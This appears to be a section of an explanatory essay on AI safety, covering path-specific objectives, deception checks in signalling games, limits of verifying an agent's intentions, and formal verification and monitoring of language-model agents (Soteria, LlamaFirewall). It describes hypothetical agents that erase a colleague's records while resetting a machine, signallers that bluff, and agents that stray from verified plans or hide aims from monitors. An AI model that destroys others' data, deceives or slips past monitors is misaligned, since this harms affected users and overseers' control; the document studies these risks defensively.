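U is the agent's total utility, π is the policy it will follow later, and ε stands for chance factors. Z is the delicate state, and Z_ā is the value Z would have if the agent took the default action ā. The agent gets credit for all the effects of action a except those that occur through changes to Z.

In the simplest example, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing, and it goes the long way, earning 1 instead of 10. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short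 way, because it responds to where the person actually is.

The method gives mixed results in the running case. If the records are the delicate state and waiting is the default action, the agent values a reset as if the records would survive. The last row describes an agent on the machine in version A that is certain of the loss and values it at −20.

| Agent | Ordinary value of a reset | Path-specific value of a reset | Choice under the new objective |
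|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9 | 9 | Resets |
| Version B | 9 | −1 | Waits |
| Version C | 9 | 5 | Resets |
| Minds the loss | −11 | 9 | Resets |

Waiting is worth 0 in every row. In version B the method works as intended. A reset that left the records in place would free no space, so the agent waits, and the job is late. In version C the agent no longer has a reason to want the records gone, but it resets for the job and they are lost anyway.

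The result is worse for the agent in the last row, which would ordinarily have waited to avoid losing the records. The new objective removes its reason to avoid harming them along with any reason to harm them. No agent in the table now intends to erase the records, but this one destroys them when it would previously have protected them.

Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent without an incentive to influence something may still influence it. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to do it much harm. They tested the method in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations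 made them drift faster.

In the games described by Sahbane and colleagues, removing the path through the target's decision stops the signaller from bluffing, but also from informing, teaching or persuading. In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message, and the target bets on the number. The signaller usually gains when the target is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a wrong bet. If the signaller gets no credit for influencing the bet, it has nothing to learn from. A different method, which checked each new policy for deception and rejected deceptive ones, let the signaller learn the best honest policy.

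Path-specific objectives also control only what training rewards. One of the CoinRun agents, for example, was rewarded for getting coins but learned to do something else. An agent trained without any reward for erasing files could likewise acquire a habit or a wish that leads it to erase them. Removing the path makes a harmful intention less likely, but someone would still have to examine the trained agent to rule it out.

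### What a harmless intention leaves open

If engineers could test whether an agent intends any harm, the agent in version A would pass the test, and so would the one that wrongly believed there was a backup, even though both destroy the records. With enough power, an indifferent or mistaken agent could cause a disaster while pursuing a harmless aim. So a guarantee about intentions can supplement limits on what an agent may do, but it can't replace them.

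An intention can also change after the check. An operator may retrain the model, give it new instructions or let it keep notes from earlier jobs. Software has a similar problem, and until recently repeating a proof took a great deal of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on both verification and testing, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Rechecking it after one feature was added took around a person-year. Donaldson thinks AI may now make such work routine, because language models have become good at writing proofs and a conventional program can check them. That would make it easier to recheck an agent after each change. It wouldn't help with an intention that the agent forms halfway through a job, unless the proof covered how its intentions can change.

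A proof also covers only the model it is about, and the engineer may have left out a variable or chosen the wrong ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may divide the world into different concepts than people do, so its planning might not look like planning to influence people even when it does influence them.

One may also doubt that anyone can specify harm well enough to forbid an agent to intend it. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification is impossible. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. H(O) measures how much information the true classification contains, and I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification captures. Young claims that

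I(O; I) < H(O)

for every specification, because harm is defined outside the specification and must therefore contain information that the specification lacks. That doesn't follow. A backup is separate from the original file and can still contain everything in it. If "harm" meant only that the colleague's records were gone, and this was as likely as not, H(O) would be one bit. A specification that checked whether the records still existed would capture all of it.

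Young's medical example is more persuasive. A system told to minimise harm must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even if it could predict every result, it would have to decide whether to reduce the total harm or the worst harm to any one person. People disagree about this, so there may be no single classification for a specification to capture.

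A rule against intending harm has this difficulty too, but a rule against intending to affect some particular thing avoids part of it. Developers who treat people's political views as delicate don't have to rank those views, but they still have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

### Verifying language-model agents in 2026

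Researchers can already prove useful things about language-model agents, but mostly about their plans and actions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent writes a plan in a small programming language before it uses any tools. A verifier checks that every step meets the requirements of the tool it uses, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys a set of policy rules. If a check fails, the agent revises the plan. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each action and blocks any that would break a rule.

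A rule for the shared machine could look like this in their notation:

∀r : Reset. ∃c : Copy-Files. c ≺ r ∧ c.machine = r.machine ∧ c.result = true

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ≺ means "comes before". Every reset of a machine must come after a successful copy of other people's files from that machine.

On 207 tasks with four language models, agents using Soteria never broke a rule, while no other method kept to the rules more than 93% of the time. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. In the transactions experiment, agents completed few tasks safely with blocking alone. Soteria may do better because its agents have a verified plan to return to after a block.

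The rule would save the records in versions A, B and C, at least at first. But once the copy is on another disk, the agent in version C has a reason to delete it too, and the agents in A and B don't. Engineers could add a rule against deleting copies, and then perhaps one against overwriting them. How many such rules they need depends partly on whether the agent wants the records gone.

Writing the rules remains difficult. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do much better. A language model also drafted the rules used by He and colleagues, who then checked them by hand.

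Some proofs assume that the language model can complete its assigned steps. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies a workflow by stating what must hold before and after each step, and assumes that a model given suitable inputs can produce a suitable result. The proof can show that the steps fit together, but not that the model will carry them out correctly.

In this field, "intent" usually means the user's intent. For example, "intent alignment" in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concerns whether an agent's action matches what the user wants. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to calling such a match "verified", since a system can only estimate what a user meant. It recommends reporting a definite pass or fail for the rules and a separate score for intent that is explicitly marked as uncertain.

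That advice would also suit claims about a language model's intentions, as long as the evidence comes from behaviour or probes. But the paper draws partly on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide a nontrivial question about behaviour for every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and engineers have verified the intentions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which store them explicitly.

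Part of Meta's LlamaFirewall reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. Of the methods Dantas and colleagues survey, this comes closest to checking a language model's own aims. Together with the system's other defences, it reduced the success rate of attacks on one benchmark to 1.75%. It relies on a language model's judgment, so it gives no proof, and it can miss aims that the agent doesn't write down.

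The deception check used by Sahbane and colleagues verifies an intention because it determines, for every possible setting of a game, whether the signaller intends to cause the target's decision. This is possible because the games last one step, the target's policy is fixed, and the signaller's utility is known exactly. A larger game could have too many settings to test, and the check needs a utility function, which nobody has for a language model.
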